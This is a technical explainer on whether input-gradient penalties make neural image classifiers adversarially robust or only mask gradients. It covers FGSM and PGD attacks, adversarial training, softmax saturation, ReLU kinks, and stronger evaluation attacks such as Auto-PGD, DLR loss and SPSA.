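# Do gradient-based regularizers make neural networks robust, or only flatten the loss at the training points?

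## Background: adversarial perturbations, sensitivity penalties and masked gradients

A gradient-based regularizer is a term in a neural network's training objective that grows when small changes to an input would sharply change the network's loss or outputs. Researchers have used such terms since the early 1990s to help networks generalize to new data. Since the mid-2010s they have also proposed them as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that the network misclassifies them.

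The usual test case is an image classifier. It takes an image $x$ as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss $\ell(x)$, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The input gradient $\nabla \ell(x)$ is the derivative of that loss with respect to the numbers in the image, with the weights held fixed.

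Attacks on classifiers are older than the current interest in deep networks. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters by editing e-mails. Around 2014, Szegedy and colleagues reported that surprisingly small changes to an input could fool deep networks. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network that had correctly recognized a panda labelled it a gibbon after each pixel value changed by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

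### Threat model and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows and may do. Here the attacker may add any perturbation $\delta$ with a chosen norm of at most $\epsilon$, and the set of these perturbations is called the perturbation ball. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest change to any single number in the image, while the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights, so it can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

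On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball has $\epsilon = 8/255$. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers, and a perturbation can change each number independently by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. A mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, a common choice is $\epsilon = 4/255$, which limits the same grey value to between 124 and 132.

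A network is robust at $x$ if its predicted class stays the same for every $\delta$ in the ball. Nobody can try every $\delta$, so papers report robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after a stated attack with a stated $\epsilon$. This is an upper bound on true robustness, since an image counts as safe whenever the attack fails. The bound can be loose. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a CIFAR-10 network, trained for robustness, that scored 87.3% on clean images. With the same ball for every attack, the network scored 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

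### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

The one-step attack in that comparison is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced. It moves every number in the image by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction the gradient predicts will raise the loss:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla \ell(x)).$$

On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, this single step with $\epsilon = 0.25$ made an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

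Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at each new point, and projects back into the ball whenever a step leaves it:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla \ell(x + \delta_t))\big).$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips each coordinate to the interval from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. Attackers usually start from a random point in the ball, and often repeat the attack from several such points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better. However, they tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and a different training method could produce a loss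 surface on which PGD gets stuck.

Adversarial training is the standard of comparison for every penalty in this field. It chooses the weights $\theta$ by solving a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \Big].$$

The inner maximization represents the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. According to *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), training with $N$ steps of PGD takes roughly $N$ times as much computation as ordinary training, and earlier PGD training on CIFAR-10 took about 80 hours.

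Training against FGSM takes far less computation than training against PGD, but the network can suddenly lose nearly all its accuracy under PGD while still resisting one-step attacks. Wong and colleagues called this collapse catastrophic overfitting. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM steps starting from the clean image, it finished with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD at $8/255$.

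### Why penalize the gradient?

If the loss were a linear function of the input, nobody would need to search for the worst perturbation. The gradient would be the same everywhere, and the worst point in the ball would follow from it directly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ordinary networks behave linearly enough for this picture to explain most adversarial examples. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the consequence as a lemma. To first order in $\epsilon$,

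$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + \epsilon \, \|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm of the one that measures the perturbation.

The linear part of the change in loss is $\delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x)$, the sum over coordinates of perturbation times derivative. Its largest value within the attacker's budget is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the attacker can set each coordinate separately, and the best choice is to move each one by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its derivative's sign. Each coordinate then adds $\epsilon$ times the absolute value of its derivative, so the total is $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. In an $\ell_2$ ball, the best choice is to point $\delta$ along the gradient, which gives $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_2$ norm.

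Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 3,072 derivatives at a CIFAR-10 image has magnitude 0.01. An FGSM step at $8/255$ then raises the loss by about 0.96, which cuts the probability of the correct class from 90% to about 34%. If the step had the same size but random signs, the individual effects would mostly cancel, and the loss would typically shift by less than 0.02. This cancellation is also why training on random noise helps so little. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images with $\pm\epsilon$ noise in every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

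To get a low worst-case loss, one can apparently minimize $\ell(x) + \epsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*$ instead of searching for perturbations. This requires a second round of backpropagation to find how the gradient's size depends on the weights, whereas PGD training needs a fresh gradient at every step of every attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also showed that training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images amounts, to first order, to penalizing the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient with weight $\epsilon/2$. This result supports the penalty only as far as FGSM training is reliable, and FGSM training can fail through catastrophic overfitting. Both methods also leave most of the perturbation ball unexamined.

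The approximation becomes exact only as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. Over a ball of finite size, it has an error term that the gradient at $x$ does not control. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledged that higher-order terms could dominate for finite perturbations, although in their experiments the first-order term seemed to matter most.

### Four kinds of penalty

The proposed regularizers differ in which quantity they penalize and how much of the perturbation ball they cover. Each adds its penalty to the ordinary loss, with a weight that sets the penalty's strength.

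- A gradient-norm penalty uses the size of the input gradient at the data point: $\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*^2$. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the squared $\ell_2$ norm, which goes back to the "double backpropagation" of Drucker and LeCun. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, matched the norm to the attack, with $\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ ball.
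- A Jacobian penalty covers the derivatives of all the network's outputs $f_c$, where the gradient norm covers only those of the loss: $\|J(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_{c,i} (\partial f_c/\partial x_i)^2$. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) gives the rationale that large entries in this matrix make predictions unstable under perturbation.
- A curvature penalty measures how much the gradient changes over a short step: $\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2$. In the version by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, $z$ is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient and $h$ is the length of the step.
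- A linearization-error penalty uses the largest gap, anywhere in the ball, between the true loss and its linear prediction: $\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} |\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x)|$. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, combined it with a term for the change in loss that the gradient itself predicts.

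The gradient-norm and Jacobian formulas involve only the data point, while the curvature formula also uses one neighbouring point. The linearization error covers the whole ball, so it requires a search for $\delta$ at each training step, much as in adversarial training, though Qin and colleagues found that a shorter search was enough.

### Gradient masking

Researchers were suspicious of small gradients before most of these proposals appeared. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) gave the name gradient masking to defences that leave a network without useful gradients for an attacker to follow but don't remove the adversarial examples. They got around such defences without using the target network's gradients, by querying the target, training a substitute on its answers, computing adversarial examples on the substitute and submitting those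 to the target.

Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.15$ and attacked it at $\epsilon = 0.3$. FGSM examples computed on the network itself fooled it 10.12% of the time, and those computed on the substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. After training at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the same two attacks succeeded 0.91% and 1.31% of the time. Training at the smaller $\epsilon$ had masked the network's weakness from a direct attack, whereas training at $\epsilon = 0.3$ had largely removed it, at least for attacks of that size.

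They also tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier one. Direct FGSM attacks failed against it, but substitute attacks worked. They attributed this to distillation shrinking the gradients in small neighbourhoods of the training points, and recommended that future work defend against finite rather than infinitesimal perturbations. This raises doubts about gradient-norm penalties, which shrink the same gradients deliberately. However, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the gradients of distilled networks often vanished numerically, so that FGSM returned the original image unchanged, whereas the gradients of their penalized networks stayed small but usable.

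Masked gradients became hard to ignore in 2018, when *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients, a kind of masking that results from the defence's design, through operations without a usable derivative, randomness at test time, or computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. New attacks broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the other partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.031$, about $8/255$.

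None of the seven was a gradient penalty of the kind listed above, so the study is not direct evidence against such penalties, but it did change the burden of proof. Finlay and Oberman, who favour gradient penalties, wrote a year later that the field greeted methods based on small gradients "with a healthy dose of skepticism". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that a network with small gradients can be hard for gradient attacks to fool and still be vulnerable to small perturbations.

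### The question

The true worst loss in the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ is $M(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(x+\delta)$. A gradient-norm penalty directly reduces $\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*$ at the training images. The open question is whether it also reduces $M(x)$, or only flattens the loss at the centre of the ball and leaves it as high as before somewhere else inside.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noticed that gradient norms differed strikingly between the training set and the test set, so a loss that is flat at the training images may not be flat at new ones, even before they are perturbed.

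Computing $M(x)$ exactly is generally intractable because finding the globally worst perturbation is NP-hard. Every attack, whether it follows gradients or uses only the network's outputs, gives a lower bound on $M(x)$. A successful attack therefore proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack may also fail to find one that exists.

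## How a loss can be flat at a data point and steep nearby

Attacks bound the worst loss $M(x)$ from below. To bound it from above, one can split the change in loss into the part that the gradient predicts and the part that it doesn't. The predicted part is $v \cdot \nabla\ell(x)$ for a perturbation $v$, and by the definition of the dual norm it is at most $\|v\|\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*$. For the rest, Finlay and Oberman take the worst case over all inputs and all perturbations up to size $\epsilon$:

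$$\omega(\epsilon) = \sup_{x,\;\|v\|\le\epsilon} \big[\ell(x+v) - \ell(x) - v\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big].$$

This is the linearization error again, with two differences. It counts only cases where the true loss is higher than the prediction, and it covers every input at once. Adding the pieces gives, for every $v$ in the ball,

$$\ell(x+v) \;\le\; \ell(x) + \|v\|\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_* + \omega(\epsilon).$$

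Dropping the last term on the right-hand side gives the first-order formula behind gradient penalties. With that term included, the inequality is exact for a ball of any size.

### Three conditions for robustness

Finlay and Oberman turn the inequality into a test for a single image, their Proposition 2.2. Choose a threshold $\ell_0$ such that the network is always correct when its loss is below $\ell_0$. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ works, because a lower loss means that the correct class has more than half of the probability. An adversarial perturbation must raise the loss to at least $\ell_0$. Substituting this into the inequality and rearranging shows that the nearest adversarial example is at least $\epsilon$ away whenever

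$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*} \;\ge\; \epsilon.$$

So a large gap between the loss and the threshold, a small gradient, and a small linearization error are together sufficient for robustness, though not necessary. Ordinary training widens the gap by lowering $\ell(x)$, and a gradient-norm penalty shrinks the gradient at the training points. Neither acts directly on the linearization error $\omega(\epsilon)$.

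A second result in the same paper addresses this gap, but its guarantee weakens if the loss becomes more curved during training. Finlay and Oberman consider an attacker who may use a perturbation $v$ of any size but incurs a penalty of $\|v\|^2/2\delta$. Training with a squared gradient penalty of weight $\lambda$ then minimizes an upper bound on the attacker's best result, provided that $\lambda = \delta/(1-\delta C)$ and $\delta < 1/C$, where $C$ is the largest curvature of the loss over all inputs. In practice they tune $\lambda$ and never compute $C$. But $C$ depends on the weights, so it can grow during training. Solving for $\delta$ gives $\delta = \lambda/(1+\lambda C)$, which shrinks as $C$ grows. With $\lambda$ fixed, the guarantee therefore applies to a weaker attacker as the network becomes more curved.

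### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has a single numerical input and the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-km})$. The variable $m$ is the distance from the decision boundary, positive on the correct side, and $k$ sets how steeply the network's score changes with distance, without moving the boundary. The data point is at $m = 0.1$, and an attacker can move it by up to $\epsilon = 0.2$, enough to cross the boundary and reach $m = -0.1$.

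| | $k = 10$ | $k = 100$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss at the point | 0.313 | 0.00005 |
| Size of the gradient at the point | 2.69 | 0.0045 |
| Worst loss, first-order prediction | 0.851 | 0.001 |
| Worst loss, second-order prediction | 1.244 | 0.010 |
| True worst loss | 1.313 | 10.0 |
| Size of the gradient 0.1 away, at the boundary | 5 | 50 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Raising $k$ from 10 to 100 makes the gradient about 600 times smaller but the true worst loss nearly eight times larger. At $k = 10$, the first-order and second-order predictions are both rough but usable. At $k = 100$, the first-order prediction is too low by a factor of about 10,000, so almost all of the worst loss is linearization error. Adding the second derivative only reduces that factor to about 1,000.

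If we drop $\omega$ from Proposition 2.2, the gap divided by the gradient estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but this estimate can be very misleading. For $k = 10$ it is 0.14, not far from the true distance of 0.1, but for $k = 100$ it is 153.

A gradient penalty also doesn't discourage the larger $k$. The objective $\ell(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*$ equals 0.851 at $k = 10$ and 0.001 at $k = 100$, and it keeps falling as $k$ increases beyond about 7.4. A training procedure that started at $k = 10$ and could adjust only $k$ would therefore keep increasing it. The penalty and the ordinary loss would both approach zero, but there would still be an adversarial example at the same distance.

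The steepness is easy to detect by measuring the gradient or the loss a short distance from the data point. A step of 0.1 reaches the boundary, where the gradient is 50, so a penalty on the change in gradient over that step would be very large. The change in loss over the same step, divided by the step's length, gives a slope of 6.9, more than a thousand times the gradient at the data point.

This matters for Finlay and Oberman's method because it only approximates the gradient penalty. They step a distance $h$ along the normalized gradient direction $d$ and penalize $\big((\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x))/h\big)^2$, which takes less computation than a second round of backpropagation. The error of this approximation is at most $\omega(h)/h$, and they argue that minimizing the approximate penalty therefore also restrains the linearization error. That is right in principle, but the restraint applies over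 the distance $h$, which they set to 0.01. In the example with $k = 100$, a step of 0.01 gives a slope of 0.0078, barely more than the gradient itself. In their version for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, the step changes each number in the image by about 0.00018, while an attacker with $\epsilon = 8/255$ may change it by up to 0.031.

### Saturated softmax

In a real classifier, $k$ corresponds to the scale of the logits, the class scores that the softmax function converts to probabilities. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves their order unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. But it also pushes the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that the loss and its gradient almost vanish.

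In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) give the cross-entropy loss for ten classes when the nine wrong logits are equal. The loss is 2.30 when the correct logit ties with the rest, 0.37 when it leads by 3, 0.05 when it leads by 5 and 0.01 when it leads by 7. Above 7, the lead can change a good deal with hardly any effect on the loss.

Yu and colleagues therefore penalized the gradient of the lead, meaning the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, and compared this with the usual penalty on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, both networks kept about 88% accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack at $\epsilon = 0.1$. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, accuracy was 19.9% with the cross-entropy penalty and 64.9% with the lead penalty. An attack that followed the logits instead of the loss gave similar results, 20.0% and 72.6%.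 Ten steps is short for an attack, so the higher figures may overstate robustness, but the sharp fall with the cross-entropy penalty is what saturation would produce.

The historical case is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier network, which are softened by dividing the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. The distilled network also trains at temperature $T$ but runs at temperature 1 afterwards. With $T = 100$, the average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for an ordinary network. On MNIST, the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount fell from 95.89% to 0.45%. Papernot and colleagues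 rejected double backpropagation, the original gradient penalty, because it "only provides constraints very near training examples", but their own defence turned out to have much the same weakness.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why. A network that has to produce confident probabilities after dividing its logits by $T$ learns logits about $T$ times larger, which stay large when the division is removed. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At that scale, the gradients are so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. Carlini and Wagner restored the division by $T$ for the attack, made two other minor changes, and got the distilled network to assign a wrong class of their choice to 96.4% of the images. The same attack succeeded on 86% of the images with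 an ordinary network.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reports new attacks that always succeeded on distilled networks. The attacks needed an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 2.2 on MNIST, compared with 1.76 without distillation, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.33. So distillation moved the boundary somewhat, but far less than the collapse of the gradients suggested. Contrary to what the account predicts, dividing the logits by $T$ did not make FGSM work again, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

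Finlay and Oberman use their bound to explain why taking the test-time temperature of a distilled network to either extreme does not make it more robust. The two cases match the two extremes of $k$ in the example. As the temperature goes to infinity, the gradient shrinks, but all classes become equally probable and the loss gap closes. As it goes to zero, the gap stays open, but the steepest slope anywhere in the input space grows without limit.

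Ordinary networks saturate too. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained several networks without any explicit regularization. When an attack failed on an image, they repeated it with a loss that targeted the second most likely class and was no longer close to zero. For one CIFAR-10 network at $\epsilon = 4/255$, this lowered accuracy from 28.66% to 9.93% under FGSM and from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD. Large weights made the problem worse. On another network, the correction lowered FGSM accuracy by 8.71 points without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and by 4.48 points with it. Ordinary training thus already pushes networks towards saturation, and a gradient penalty pushes them further.

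### Kinks in ReLU networks

Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$, so their logits are piecewise linear. Within each piece, the gradient of the logits is constant and their second derivative is zero, but at the edge the gradient can jump to any value.

Suppose that the correct class leads by $3 - 100\max(0,\, t - 0.01)$ after a step of length $t$ in some direction. At $t = 0$ the lead is 3 and every derivative in that direction is zero, but by $t = 0.04$ the lead has fallen to zero. In the logistic example the second derivative at the data point was small but not zero. Here, no penalty on exact derivatives at the data point can detect the drop, whatever their order. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge this problem for ReLU networks, which is one reason they define $\omega$ without assuming that a second derivative exists.

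Lee and Chandrakasan measured how often an attack crosses kinks in a small CIFAR-10 network. An FGSM step at $8/255$ switched 7.73% of the ReLU units on or off, and changed the selected input in 20.60% of the max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values. They then computed gradients through smooth substitutes for both kinds of unit. This usually changed accuracy against PGD by about one point or less, but it had a larger effect with FGSM, in one case lowering accuracy from 49.74% to 39.69%. PGD recomputes the gradient after each short step, so it can usually get past a kink as long as the gradient on the near side isn't zero.

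*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reports a more extreme case on MNIST, in a network trained with PGD against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, the network kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD but only 14.0% against the Boundary attack, which uses the network's predictions and no gradients. An ordinary network showed the usual order, with lower accuracy under PGD (11.0%) than under the Boundary attack (31.0%). The loss of the robustly trained network behaves like a step function, flat around the image and then suddenly high.

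A remark in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) suggests how a loss can be flat at a data point and steep nearby. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and rounding each pixel to black or white gives $\ell_\infty$ robustness similar to that from adversarial training. Rounding undoes any small change to a pixel, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. But an $\ell_2$ attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels and push them past the rounding threshold. The flatness, which arises without any gradient penalty, reflects real protection against the $\ell_\infty$ attack but gives false reassurance about the $\ell_2$ attack.

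### Flat at training points, steep at test points

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, the average gradient norm fell on the training set and rose on the test set, so the gap between them widened. The gap also grew with the number of input dimensions $d$, roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. They suggest that away from the training points, a network tends to return to the gradients it had at initialization. The gap appeared in networks trained with PGD, so it isn't specific to penalties.

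This case affects evaluation differently from saturation or a kink. If the gradient at a test image is large and informative, an ordinary gradient attack will find the adversarial example, so anyone who runs one will see that the network is not robust there. It would be a mistake, though, to take a low penalty value on the training set as evidence of robustness.

### Two shapes of masking

In all the cases of masking so far, the loss is flat at the data point and steep farther away. The gradient at the point is zero or too small for the computer to represent, so an attack that starts there has no direction to follow.

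A loss can also be steep at the point and then fall. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found this in networks trained on one-step attacks. Such training lowers the loss at the one place where the attack lands. A network can reach a low loss there by becoming robust, or by curving the loss near the image so that the gradient points in a harmless direction. They compared an ImageNet classifier trained this way with an ordinary one of the same architecture. A one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the ordinary network, but 7% on the trained one. The directions of the two attacks also agreed less on the trained network, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13. The trained network's average gradient norm was larger, 0.17 against 0.10, so excessive flatness cannot explain the weak one-step attack. The trained network misclassified 36.3% of one-step examples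 computed on a different, undefended network, but 26.6% of those computed on itself. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) later plotted the same profile, a sharp rise in loss near the image followed by a rapid fall.

A gradient-norm penalty discourages this second shape because it penalizes a steep slope at the data point. It does not penalize a loss that is flat at the point and rises steeply nearby, so it directly encourages that form of masking. The shape also affects which attacks are informative. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient was enough to reveal that the networks of Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues were vulnerable. A random step is less likely to help when the flat region is wide or when only a few directions lead out of it.

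### Can penalties at data points restrain the loss between them?

The logistic example puts gradient penalties at a disadvantage because it has only one data point. If the data are instead spread evenly between $m = 0$ and $m = 0.2$, the average gradient is the total change in loss across that interval divided by its length, so it includes any steep part of the interval. Raising $k$ from 10 to 100 now increases the average gradient from 2.8 to 3.5. The average squared gradient, which most penalties use, rises from about 9 to about 97. With enough data, the penalty therefore discourages raising $k$, which it rewarded when there was only one data point.

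CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so the data cover very little of the perturbation balls around them. Any argument that a loss flat at the images is also flat nearby therefore has to rely on the network's structure. Every image passes through the same weights, and training may have difficulty finding weights that make the loss flat at each image but steep just beside it. Experiments are needed to determine whether training finds such weights.

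Simon-Gabriel and colleagues have some evidence that gradient penalties do more than flatten the loss at the data points. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with gradient penalties, one-step attacks and PGD. Vulnerability to PGD followed the average gradient norm almost exactly, regardless of the training method, and all of these methods traded accuracy for robustness at about the same rate. If the penalized networks had been flat only at the data points, they should have been more vulnerable than expected from their gradient norms. But the attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the common limit of $8/255$ (3.1%), and a linear approximation of the loss is naturally more accurate for smaller changes.

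Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the protection weakens as the allowed perturbation grows. On CIFAR-10, their penalized network kept 54.6% accuracy under a ten-step attack at $\epsilon = 3/255$ and 20.3% at $9/255$, while a network trained with PGD fell from 64.2% to 41.1%. They attribute this weakening to the limited range of the Taylor approximation.

Finlay and Oberman provide more direct evidence by measuring the linearization error itself. For $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.5, their estimate of $\omega$ fell from 1.80 in an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.02 in a strongly penalized one. This supports the idea that the penalty affects the loss beyond the data points. However, they estimated $\omega$ by sampling perturbations and extrapolating to the maximum, which can miss a rare direction where the error is large, and they report that the resulting robustness bound failed on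 some test images.

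## Attacks and checks that separate robustness from masked gradients

An attack that finds no adversarial example may have stopped too early or had no usable gradient to follow, and these problems have different fixes.

### More steps and more starting points

The simplest check is to run PGD for longer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend doubling the number of steps and confirming that the attack doesn't succeed on more images. For perturbations of size $8/255$ on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million. They also suggest using at least ten random starting points.

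Ten restarts can be far too few. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are defences that add a penalty on the logits to the training loss. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tested both on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$. When PGD ran from 10,000 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 4.1% with clean logit pairing and from 70.6% to 5.0% with logit squeezing. Evidently, a network trained with a penalty can have a loss surface on which nearly every run gets stuck, unlike the networks on which Mądry and colleagues tested restarts.

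Extra steps also help little if the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off before it reaches the highest loss. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 networks. The exceptions were mainly networks with masked gradients, where PGD did best with steps of $2\epsilon$ throughout.

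### Losses that do not saturate

Suppose that a classifier has two classes, and let $m$ be the lead of the correct logit over the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla \ell = -(1-p)\,\nabla m, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The attacker needs only the vector $\nabla m$, which shows which pixel changes reduce the lead. The factor $1-p$ only scales this vector. It is 0.12 at a lead of 2, 0.0067 at a lead of 5, and $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at a lead of 20. A small factor alone doesn't weaken an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which uses only the gradient's signs. But in 32-bit arithmetic, $p$ rounds to 1 at a lead of about 17, which can set part or all of the gradient to zero, depending on how the software computes it. Above a lead of about 104, $e^{-m}$ itself rounds to zero, so every coordinate of the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move.

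If the attacker maximizes $-m$ instead, the gradient is $-\nabla m$ no matter how large the lead is. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes this gradient 100 times larger but doesn't change the signs of its entries.

With more than two classes, the Carlini-Wagner loss is $\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$, where $z_y$ is the correct logit. It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), also divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

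$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss doesn't change when all the logits are rescaled, so an extreme scale cannot mask its gradients. The choice of loss can decide whether a network appears robust. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a targeted version of DLR. Croce and Hein showed that dividing this network's logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective. Another network kept 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with DLR.

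An attack using a margin loss of this kind moves toward whichever wrong class is currently closest, and it may fail to reach that class even when it could reach another. A multi-targeted attack runs once for each wrong class, or for the most likely ones, and succeeds if any run does. Croce and Hein compared DLR attacks on nine target classes with an untargeted DLR attack from five random starts. The targeted version gave lower accuracy for 35 of 36 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. For one network, it reduced the measured accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

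### Attacks without gradients

None of this helps if the logits themselves are flat at the current point, as in the ReLU example with a kink. Gradient-free attacks instead compare the network's outputs at points a finite distance apart.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned an older optimization method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), into an attack. It estimates the gradient of a margin loss $f$ as

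$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x + h v_i) - f(x - h v_i)}{2h}\, v_i,$$

where each $v_i$ is a random vector of $+1$s and $-1$s. The attack then steps and projects as PGD does. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, each direction needs two queries whatever the size of the image, while measuring one coordinate at a time would need 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. The individual estimates are very noisy, so the attacker must average many of them. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used a batch of 8,192 for each of 40 steps, or about 330,000 samples per image. SPSA left that network with 64.9% accuracy, compared with 61.1% under PGD.

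Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to attack a defence that applies JPEG compression, which has no usable derivative, to each image before classifying it. Adversarial examples computed on the undefended network left the defence with 15% accuracy on ImageNet at $\epsilon = 2/255$, and SPSA reduced this to 0%. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, however, accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images.

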